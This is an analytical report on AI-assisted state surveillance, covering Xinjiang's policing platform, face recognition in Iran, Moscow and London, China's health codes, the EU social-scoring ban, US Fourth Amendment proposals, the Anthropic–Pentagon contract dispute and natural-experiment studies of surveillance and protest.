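Xinjiang, in China's far west, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Uyghur rioters killed nearly 200 people there in 2009, most of them Han Chinese, and attacks in several Chinese cities killed dozens more from 2013 onward. In late 2016 the authorities sharply escalated a campaign against what they called terrorism and extremism, then detained up to a million people in "political education" camps. They chose whom to investigate with the help of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that gathers data on everyone in the region.

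Most of what outsiders know about the platform comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. They had no password and did not connect to the central servers, so they could learn what officers had to look for and record, but not exactly how the central system chose people.

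The app lists 36 types of person for special attention. A few have some connection with violence, such as relatives of people who blew themselves up. Others are people who collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", had more children than the law allowed, seldom used their front door, gave up their smartphone, or used an abnormal amount of electricity. Another type covers people who, for no apparent reason, stay away from activities organised by the party or local government. That rule seems unlikely to uncover a bomb plot, but it would identify people who lack enthusiasm for the party. Officers also had to check for 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp and many of the virtual private networks (VPNs) that people use to get around censorship.

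An officer received each flag by phone as an "investigative mission". The officer visited the flagged person, asked about relatives, travel and foreign contacts, sometimes searched their phone, and recorded whether they seemed suspicious. An official who did this work told Human Rights Watch (2020) that in the early days, police and the village committee would then take a suspicious person into custody. Neither courts nor prosecutors appear to have been involved.

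A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture includes officials' reasons for detaining them. According to the list, the platform flagged one woman, Ms T, for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. Human Rights Watch called the number, and her sister answered. Officials detained a man for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s and letting his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. They cited terrorism or extremism for about a tenth of the detainees, but did not accuse anyone in this group of taking part in violence. Around four in five people in the group were listed because of something a relative had done.

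The source of the Aksu list is anonymous, so Human Rights Watch checked it in several ways. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 people on it as close relatives, and two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched entries on the Supreme People's Court's blacklist of debtors. The phone call to Ms T's sister is better evidence than either, because a forger would have had to know about her.

According to police bulletins obtained by ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in about a week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested 706. They placed another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not yet deal with 5,508, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. Excluding those 5,508, officials detained about 87 per cent of the people flagged. Queensland's reviewers dropped most of the drivers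 the AI flagged, but Xinjiang's reviewers had orders to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication", while a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents told ICIJ that they fully matched the official templates.

Sources disagree about how much the platform used AI to pick people out. That specialist, James Mulvenon, described it as a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes AI for human judgement. In an investigation published by Fortune (2025), the Associated Press described the technology as predictive policing, largely designed and built by American companies, and reported that it graded virtually the entire Uyghur population. But Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seemed to run on simple conditions, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate the driver". Yang (2019),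 a Financial Times journalist, saw no evidence that AI was making decisions about individuals, and Sania and colleagues also conclude that simple rules determined the detentions. The evidence for simple rules is stronger because it comes partly from the app's code, although the central system could contain more than the app reveals. AI did help to collect the data, through facial recognition cameras.

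Yang adds that a police force needs an accurate model only if it faces consequences for arresting the wrong people. Police in Xinjiang seem to have faced very few. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said that once every locality had an arrest quota, he and his colleagues began to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism. Later, worn out by the number of checks, they instead asked leading questions ("You didn't go anywhere?") and filed whatever answer would close the case. The Intercept (2021) used a leaked police database from Ürümqi, the regional capital, and found that the authorities there were trying to weed out "filler" tips that police and citizens had submitted to inflate their numbers.

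Little has been published about the platform itself since 2025. Sania and colleagues, who examined most of their sources in summer 2025, list it among the systems that were still expanding. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that mass surveillance continues and that hundreds of thousands of people remain in prison, although some camps appear to have closed. The Financial Times' *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (2026) cites official data showing more than 578,000 prosecutions in Xinjiang between 2017 and 2022. The same investigation estimated that the region can hold about 627,000 detainees without overcrowding, according to Campaign for Uyghurs' *New Research Exposes China’s Evolving Uyghur Genocide Strategy* (2026).

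The most detailed recent testimony comes from Zhang Yabo, a Han Chinese policeman who served in southern Xinjiang until late 2023. He spoke to the researcher Adrian Zenz for *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, published in Foreign Policy in 2026. Early in 2023, Zhang's superiors set quotas for detentions of up to 15 days. To fill them, village officials went back over ten years of residents' lives, looking for anyone who had missed a flag-raising ceremony or owned dumbbells. In his account, the quotas and the village officials drove this campaign, and the platform has no part in it. Zhang gave Zenz documents to confirm his service, but he is a single witness, and the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, which published his testimony, campaigns against the Chinese government.

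### Cameras, informers and the hijab in Iran

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In late summer 2022 the government announced that it would use face recognition to identify uncovered women on public transport, by comparing their pictures with the national identity card database. A few weeks later Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died in custody after police arrested her for wearing her hijab improperly, and protests spread across the country. The government announced its plan before these protests began, although *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) presents the cameras as a reaction to them.

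*The changing face of protest*, Loucaides's 2024 investigation for the magazine Rest of World, includes one woman's account of how enforcement worked. Maryam said she sat in the courtyard of a Tehran café in spring 2023 with her hair uncovered. Months later a court summoned her and showed her a photograph of herself there. She signed a statement that her headscarf had slipped by accident, although she had not been wearing one, and paid a fine.

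Maryam was sure that face recognition had identified her. But when another woman in court complained about the photographer, the judge replied that photographers were paid to do this job. So a person probably took the pictures. Software may then have matched Maryam's face to her identity card, or someone at the café may have known her name.

The authorities also ask the public to help. They post pictures of suspects online, and an app called Nazer lets people report women who break the dress code. According to the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran in March 2025, a police officer or an approved member of the public can report a woman in a car by entering the number plate, place and time. As with England's litter fines, this works without anyone having to recognise a face. The car's owner then receives a text message warning that police may impound the car if the offence is repeated.

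There is some evidence that Iran uses face recognition. Commuters in the city of Mashhad saw their photographs and names on a screen as they entered the metro, and the authorities confirmed that the technology was in use. Iran has also bought smart cameras from the Chinese company Tiandy. However, Azin Mohajerin, who worked with volunteers to document the arrests of protesters, told Loucaides that they could not prove face recognition was used in any of them. Azam Jangravi, a researcher at Citizen Lab, thought Iran could not yet use it widely and was mainly using the idea of it to frighten people. Both made these comments by early 2024, and Iran may have become more capable since.

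Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women kept defying the dress code despite the cameras. In January 2026, millions of people joined an uprising in all 31 provinces, the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. The government resorted to live ammunition and foreign militias to put it down, and more than 30,000 people may have died. Surveillance may still have deterred some smaller protests before then, or helped the police find participants afterwards. But once so many people were acting together, the threat of identification did not keep them at home.

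### Face recognition in the Moscow metro

Moscow began connecting street cameras to face recognition software in 2017 and extended the system to its metro the following year. Matulionyte and Zalnieriute (2024) report in *Power and Protest* that the city used 105,000 such cameras during the pandemic to enforce self-isolation and identified at least 200 people who had broken it. Metro passengers can also pay their fare by showing their face at the barrier. Sania and colleagues note that officials promoted the metro's system, Sfera, as a modern convenience, but that it also draws on passport and local government databases. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and security services from its restrictions.

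In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, two policemen stopped Yulia Zhivtsova, an English teacher, on a metro platform and addressed her by her full name. They had a photograph of her on a phone, taken when police detained her at an anti-war protest the month before. Her hair was a different colour in the photograph, and they took a while to decide she was the right person. Another demonstration was being held in the city that day. Zhivtsova was on her way to a shopping mall and had no plans to attend, but they held her for a few hours.

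Sfera identified her in the metro again that September, on the day of a government rally, and police stopped her. This time officers at the station noticed that she had "No to war" tattooed on her hand and charged her with discrediting the military. She was later fined 50,000 roubles (about $540) and left the country.

Loucaides also spoke to a man who had written "no war" on a metro map. Police detained him for 40 hours, showed him a video of himself writing it, and released him with a fine. The next time he took the metro, an officer stopped him again, apparently because nobody had taken him off the list. The man explained that he had already paid the fine, and the officer said that this was not his problem.

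OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, documented 595 cases of face recognition being used against dissenters between 2021 and early 2024. In 141 of them, police detained people in the metro to keep them away from protests. These numbers are small compared with the more than 20,000 political arrests the group counted in 2022 alone. The true number of face recognition cases is probably higher, because police often tell detainees about the technology but court papers rarely mention it.

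In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures online and detained him in the metro a few days later, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of his one-man demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Anastasopoulos and Lian call it a landmark ruling against mass face recognition without strict legal safeguards. The court could hear the case only because the events took place before September 2022, when Russia stopped being bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. The judgment therefore matters mainly for countries that still accept the court's authority. In 2024 a Russian civil society group said it believed that Moscow police had used face recognition to track down people who attended the funeral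 of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

Stanislav Seleznev, a digital rights lawyer, said that mass protests in Russia "practically disappeared" after spring 2022. A protester whom police had traced through surveillance pictures thought fear of face recognition was one of the main reasons, especially in Moscow. It probably contributed, but at about the same time Russia made anti-war speech a crime punishable by five years in prison, police made thousands of arrests, and some activists left the country. Interviews cannot separate these causes. Comparing protests in regions that adopted face recognition early and late would be more informative, since it spread from five Russian regions in 2021 to 62 by early 2024.

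### Health codes and the Henan depositors

During the pandemic, Chinese residents had to show a code on their phone to travel or enter many public places. Software gave each person a green, yellow or red code based on information such as travel history, test results and contact with infected people. A red code could mean quarantine. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the system was set to be highly sensitive, so it gave red codes to people who posed no risk, often without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

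In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings after a corruption scandal. When depositors tried to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money, many found that their Covid health codes had turned red, although they had not been exposed to the virus. The city's disciplinary authorities later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and punished five officials. Depositors still gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch that July, and men in plain clothes attacked them. Within days the authorities announced they would start repaying people with smaller deposits.

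Officials already knew who the depositors were and changed their codes by hand, without AI identifying them as a threat. They could do this only because the state had persuaded or obliged almost everyone to carry the code, for a purpose that made sense to most people. A red code stops people from boarding a train even if they don't fear the later punishment that makes cameras a deterrent.

The national government never approved the use of health codes against protesters, so the Henan case is good evidence that local officials will misuse a tool for restricting people's movement if they have one. It is weak evidence that such controls last, because the government dropped most uses of the codes in December 2022, soon after the White Paper protests against pandemic controls.

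### Software and manpower

AI made the clearest difference in Moscow. No police force could staff every metro station with officers who remembered the faces of thousands of protesters, and without the software Zhivtsova would almost certainly have reached the mall. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, but much less reliable at picking unknown "risky" people out of millions. Moscow's metro system did the easier task, while Xinjiang's platform attempted the harder one, and the authorities acted on its results despite its poor precision.

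In Xinjiang the platform depended heavily on human labour. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents, and some stayed in Uyghur homes. The 2023 quotas suggest that village officials could keep detaining people with little help from prediction. Computers probably made the earlier campaign faster and more thorough, because an officer with a notebook would not have known about four phone calls from abroad. But they are less likely to have been the reason for it, since the party had already decided to treat foreign contacts and religious practice as threats.

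Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, make a similar point about China as a whole. Its digital surveillance supplements neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations that the party has built up over decades. Even so, they report that recorded protests over matters such as unpaid wages and land seizures have continued to rise, though they accept that there might have been more without surveillance. They worry more about governments that lack China's manpower but can now buy some of the same capabilities ready-made. Face recognition has spread rapidly across Russia's regions, which gives some support to that worry.

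Rights groups and journalists investigated all four cases because they were alarming, so the cases show what governments can do but are weak evidence of how often they do it. The best leaks from Xinjiang also date from the peak of the detentions, between 2016 and 2019. *The Karakax List*, an analysis of another leaked file, covers 311 people who had been in a camp and were related to someone who had gone abroad and not returned. It is good evidence that officials treated such relatives as suspect. But because the list includes only people who were interned, we can't use it to estimate how many others with relatives abroad the police left alone. Interviews have a different bias, because people who talk to foreign reporters are likely to be braver than average or to have already left the country. People who were frightened into silence, or who came to agree with the authorities, are much harder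 to find.

Among those who did talk, enforcement changed conduct much more than opinions. Zhivtsova stopped going to protests after her detention in March 2022, but she also got the tattoo then. Maryam signed a false statement in court but still goes out with her hair uncovered, watching for anyone who might photograph her. A Uyghur man told Yang that he could now pray only at home, and that even there "they" would know.

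Zhang, the former policeman, says the authorities had effectively eradicated traditional customs and religious beliefs in his area by late 2023. He could see whether people still prayed openly, but villagers had every reason to hide their beliefs from the police. His account of the children is more convincing. He describes a generation growing up detached from the Uyghur language, which schools there forbid. Campaign for Uyghurs cites an estimate that around 90 per cent of children in one southern county were in boarding schools by 2024. If Uyghur beliefs and customs do die out in Xinjiang, the schools will probably have contributed more than the policing platform.

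## AI policing in democracies and the laws that restrict it

London's Metropolitan Police and the Moscow metro both use software that alerts officers when a passer-by's face matches one on a watchlist. The two systems differ mainly in who is on the list, what officers do after an alert, and whether anyone outside the police can overrule them.

### Live face recognition in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests as a result, about three for every 10,000 faces, according to SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts that year, none of which led to an arrest. It also reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, with over 1,400 people charged or cautioned.

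In a smaller trial in Croydon, south London, the Met fixed cameras to lampposts instead of vans for six months. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests, and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert. Another smaller trial, by London's rail police, cost £320,000 and led to no arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

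| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Met cameras, 2025 | Over 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| London rail trial | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

Police defend facial recognition mainly by pointing to the people they catch. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* mentions a woman in Croydon who had been wanted for more than 20 years and a man wanted for rape. The Met also lists protecting vulnerable people among the technology's uses, but its arrest figures don't show how many missing people it has found.

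The evidence for deterrence is weaker. The Met credits the Croydon cameras with a 10.5 per cent fall in crime compared with the same months a year earlier. The arrest figures (173 arrests, one every 35 minutes) imply only about 100 hours of scanning, or roughly four hours a week. That might still have kept some offenders away, but comparing Croydon with its own past cannot rule out other causes of the fall.

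False alerts are rare, but they may affect black people disproportionately. According to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved black people. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. If black people had made up 13.5 per cent of those scanned, their share of London's population, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about four times in a million. The result would be unsurprising only if nearly half the people scanned were black. Even so, the software may not be worse at recognising black faces, and the Met cites independent tests that found it balanced at the settings the force uses. People tend to be mistaken for someone who looks like them, so a watchlist with many black people would also produce more false alerts for black passers-by.

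A more accurate system would still raise the concern about conformity, because it would be better at enforcing any rule, good or bad. Big Brother Watch (2025), a campaign group, says the cameras risk making London "feel like an open prison". The Met replies that it signposts its cameras and that about 80 per cent of Londoners support them. Both could be right, because a majority can support cameras that make a minority afraid to attend a demonstration.

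The range of uses is growing. In October 2026 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, defended using live face recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, which covers people's right to be in the country as well as crime. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) includes a warning from the3million, a group for EU citizens in Britain, that errors in official records could cause false alerts. In November, 100 Met officers began a trial of handheld face recognition, which Big Brother Watch (2026) also opposed. Permanent cameras were due to start scanning Christmas shoppers on Oxford Street in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

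Britain has no law written specifically for facial recognition cameras. Police rely on their general powers, data protection and human rights law, and policies they write themselves. A court upheld the Met's policy in 2026, finding that its safeguards were clear enough to comply with human rights law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) has since announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the Police Reform Bill would contain these measures. The biometrics commissioner supports the plan but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards.

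Campaigners disagree about whether the government should follow the European Union's AI Act. Liberty, a civil liberties group, told the government to do so by allowing the most intrusive uses only for a short list of purposes and with independent authorisation. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advises against following the Act, arguing that its safeguards are vague and easy to get round.

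### Immigrants and protesters in the United States

*The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) reports that hundreds of state and local police agencies in the United States use face recognition. New York and Chicago have networks of thousands or tens of thousands of cameras, and officers can search the footage for a particular car or item of clothing. Some wrong matches have led to wrongful arrests. The United States does not appear to publish national totals comparable to the Met's, so it is much harder to tell how many people these systems scan or how often they find a suspect.

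The Department of Homeland Security, which enforces immigration law, has put a face recognition app on its agents' phones. The app, Mobile Fortify, compares a photograph of someone's face with government databases. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit in January 2026 that agents had used it more than 100,000 times. According to the department's privacy paperwork, people cannot refuse a scan, and the department keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. News reports from Minneapolis in January 2026 described agents scanning people who were protesting against immigration raids or filming them.

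Licence plate readers do something similar for cars. Flock, the best-known supplier, lets police forces search one another's cameras, so an officer in one state can track a car through others. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined ten months of search records in 2025 and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. In October 2026, Crow's Nest reported that an intelligence centre in Orange County had told police to monitor people who opposed Flock's cameras. Opposing a camera contract at a council meeting is clearly lawful. Residents can still win such arguments, though. That same week, the head of Ulster County, New York, barred county agencies from using Flock cameras.

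Social media monitoring is the hardest of the three to measure. According to The Innovator's opinion column *How AI Is Fueling The Age Of Mass Surveillance*, contractors advertise the ability to scan millions of posts and summarise them with AI for agencies including Homeland Security, but this doesn't prove that the agencies use it. The government's proposal to make visa waiver applicants hand over five years of their social media history is better evidence that officials want the data.

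The column also describes Palantir's ImmigrationOS, a platform that combines movement tracking with behavioural profiles. Its author notes that the president told the Justice Department in September 2025 to investigate activists and organisations on the political left, and she argues that such databases would make orders like that easy to carry out. Her argument fairly describes what the government could do, but it is not evidence that the government has used ImmigrationOS this way.

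The case for American systems is largely the same as in Britain. A plate reader can find a stolen car or a kidnapper's van within minutes. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, made a much broader claim for deterrence at a meeting with financial analysts in September 2024. He described police body cameras that would send video to headquarters all the time, while AI watched for problems and reported them. He said such supervision would have prevented five officers from killing a man in Memphis. Then he extended the idea to everyone else. "Citizens will be on their best behavior," he said, because the system would constantly record and report what was going on.

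Critics usually quote only Ellison's sentence about citizens, which is a little unfair because cameras on police officers can protect the public. But citizens, unlike officers, have not accepted supervision in return for power over other people. Ellison also did not say who would decide what counts as best behaviour.

### The European ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring since 2 February 2025. The ban covers companies as well as governments. It applies to AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. Such a system is illegal if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that meets either of two conditions:

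- The treatment takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.
- The treatment is unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour or its seriousness.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret scoring broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and one organisation can produce it for another. Bad treatment includes being singled out for extra inspections, even if the inspectors find nothing. The guidelines allow assessments with a specific and lawful purpose, such as a lender's check on whether a borrower can repay, as long as the data are relevant and the consequences proportionate.

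Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to score how likely households are to be committing fraud. If the system compares declared income with tax and benefit records, and a high score leads only to a fair check by an official, it is probably legal. It would count as "high-risk", a category that requires safeguards such as documentation and human oversight. If the agency adds the nationality of a claimant's spouse or the claimant's social media activity, the system probably becomes illegal. The guidelines give a nearly identical example. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on a system's details, so an outsider who knows only that an agency uses a fraud score cannot tell whether the system is lawful.

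A score like the one in Meritown, the Chinese model city, looks like an easier case. An AI system that scored Europeans in the same way would meet both conditions, because it would carry penalties from one part of life into another and punish people for lawful complaints.

But Meritown relied on clerks and a fixed table of points, and used very little AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A European city that copied Meritown's manual system might escape the ban, although it would almost certainly break data protection and human rights law. If the city used cameras to detect offences or a language model to assess reports, the ban would probably apply. It would probably not cover China's court blacklist of debtors, which affects far more people than any city score, because a court adds each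 person for failing to pay a particular judgment.

Separate rules cover face recognition. Police may use it on the public in real time only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list. They need a national law that permits it and approval from a judge or independent authority, though in an emergency the approval can follow within 24 hours. Looser rules apply to searching recorded footage, even though being identified the next day is little better for a protester who fears identification. French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters in October 2026, according to Crow's Nest.

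Companies that break the ban on social scoring risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined, which is an odd gap because the ban is so often explained by reference to governments. No regulator appears to have punished anyone for social scoring under the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which would include the lawful version of the welfare score, but it did not propose relaxing the ban.

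### Tokson's account of the Fourth Amendment

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's bans, so legal limits on AI policing depend heavily on the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Courts have traditionally given little protection to what people do in public, reasoning that anyone could have seen it. That reasoning is weaker now that watching someone for a month no longer requires a team of officers.

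Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, is especially worried about selective enforcement. Police can arrest someone if they have probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the person has committed an offence. Pervasive cameras could give them probable cause against almost everyone for something minor, such as speeding or jaywalking. An arrest lets officers search the person and often the car. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of a Texas mother for a seatbelt offence punishable only by a fine. In Queensland, where cameras detect the same offence, the offender gets a letter in the post. An American police chief with similar cameras could choose to arrest only the offenders who had criticised the police.

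Privacy law usually considers one search at a time. Tokson wants courts to treat the Fourth Amendment as a protection against authoritarian government as well, and to assume from the start that an AI system will become pervasive and that officials will use it aggressively. He proposes several limits:

- Police could search stored video after someone had reported a crime, but only for places or people clearly connected with it.
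- Courts or legislatures could restrict these searches to serious crimes.
- AI systems could not generate crime reports of their own.
- Police robots could never use deadly force to defend themselves, and a human operator would normally have to direct any deadly force used to protect civilians.
- Local civilian boards could decide which crimes AI systems may police.

The rule against AI-generated crime reports would do the most to prevent full enforcement. It would ban the automatic fine for a dropped wrapper, because a person would have to notice and report the litter first. It would also ban cameras like Queensland's, which may well save lives by catching drivers looking at their phones. A legislature could make an exception for dangerous driving, though each exception would make the next one easier to justify.

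Tokson's proposal would not require police to get a warrant naming a particular suspect before every search, so the cameras could keep much of their usefulness. American courts do not appear to have adopted the proposal.

### Anthropic and the defence department

Some AI developers restrict surveillance through their contracts. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but still forbade using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The two positions conflict because much mass surveillance may be lawful. A bill to stop agencies buying the kinds of records described by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

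Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new language, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had made its own deal with the department within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, but it allows all lawful uses.

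The department argued that it could not depend on a supplier able to change the model's behaviour. It said an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The department's complaint has a reasonable basis, since voters did not choose Anthropic to decide what the government may do. Amodei partly agrees. He told CBS News that Congress should set the limits on mass surveillance, and that companies were imposing their own limits until it did.

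Anthropic brought cases under two laws, with different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and had wanted to make "a public example" of it. Her order permanently blocks the punishment but lets the Pentagon choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a broader law from 2018. C4ISRNet's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as a victory for President Trump. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented, warning that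 any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had apparently not decided by 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems.

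### Which limits a government can remove

A government can escape a developer's terms more easily than any other limit, because it can hire a competitor, as the defence department did. It could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Contract terms would stop a determined government only if every capable supplier insisted on them and the government had no adequate model of its own. Training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders would build the restriction into the model, but would not prevent legal surveillance.

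Police policies are not much stronger. The Met decides where to place its cameras and can change its policy, although a court could strike down the new version. The planned British law would bind the police, but Parliament could repeal it by a simple majority. Britain must also respect the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty applied in the *Glukhin* ruling against Moscow's use of face recognition, but a British government could withdraw from it with six months' notice.

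No single European government can repeal the AI Act, because any change needs a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of member states. A government can still ignore the Act or look for exceptions, and the Act does not cover systems used only for national security. Hungary tested it almost immediately, in March 2025, when its parliament passed a law to ban Pride marches and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Digital rights groups argued that this broke the new EU rules, but the EU did not stop the law before the march in June. A crowd that organisers put at well over 100,000 marched anyway, and the police then decided not to penalise them, apparently more because of the crowd's size than because of the Act.

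The US Constitution is the hardest of these limits to remove openly, because an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But a government doesn't need to change the Fourth Amendment if judges decide that searching camera footage or buying data is not a "search". Presidents appoint federal judges for life with the Senate's consent. Life tenure slows a new government that wants to weaken protection, and would equally slow a later one that wanted to restore it.

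## Natural experiments on surveillance, protest and compliance

Interviews could not show how much face recognition contributed to the decline of protest in Moscow. Natural experiments can better estimate the effects of surveillance when it differed between places or periods for reasons largely unrelated to protest. Most come from China, because its police introduced new systems in stages and its finance ministry keeps a database of what they bought.

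### Face recognition and unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest, and whether the technology then reduces it. They matched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 face recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts between these companies and police or other security bodies. They measured unrest using GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports, which contained 9,267 relevant events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter of these were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as a threatened boycott.

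Police responded to unrest by buying more face recognition software and high-resolution cameras. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surrounding counties) rose by one standard deviation, face recognition purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how widely something usually varies. A year after buying the software, police were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

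Beraja and colleagues say they cannot estimate the effect on unrest directly because of this buying pattern. Police buy most where there has been unrest, and unrest in one quarter tends to continue into the next, so a simple comparison could make an effective system look as if it caused protests. In average weather, for example, unrest was higher where police had built up both software and cameras, probably because they had bought the equipment where they expected unrest.

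Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which police do not control. On days when people protest elsewhere in China, a prefecture's weather affects whether people there protest too. The researchers used a statistical procedure to find the best predictors of unrest among 18 weather measures and combinations of them. Thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere was among the strongest. They could then check whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more face recognition.

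Protest-friendly weather raised unrest less in prefectures where the police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. A larger combined stock of software and cameras cut the effect of the weather by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that police needed the software to make use of the footage.

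AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services did not have this effect, so the result probably isn't just a sign of local governments that are well run or keen on technology. A history of unrest did not have this effect either. But nobody assigned the software at random. A prefecture that bought more of it may also have sent more officials to talk to likely protesters, or put more pressure on their employers, and those measures could explain the result instead.

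The main estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to about half. It applies to protests that a change in the weather can start or stop, and people who would protest in any weather may be harder for cameras to deter.

The companies that sold the software benefited too. Beraja and colleagues found that firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter released about 10 more software products than expected over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent, including software for shops and other commercial customers. Their chance of starting to export tripled. These firms had not been growing faster than others before they won the contracts, which makes it more likely that the contracts caused the growth.

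This matters for how long autocracies last because economists have long expected them to hold back innovation and so weaken themselves. Beraja and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which spending on repression funds better AI and better AI strengthens the regime. But the evidence for the cycle covers only a few years, and counting registered products gives minor and major releases equal weight. The firms made only 176 export deals in total, so the tripling started from a low base. The researchers do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

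### More arrests and slower growth in welfare

A dictator who doesn't know who the committed opponents are has to keep a lot of people content. Xu argued in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) that once surveillance lets police find the few people likely to organise a protest, the government can arrest them and has less reason to spend money on everyone else.

Xu tested the idea on about 3,000 Chinese counties and urban districts, using the Golden Shield, a national police project. Its first phase, which early adopters had finished by 2005, linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a petitioner on a police list books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. The second phase put street cameras in about 660 pilot counties in three waves, completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

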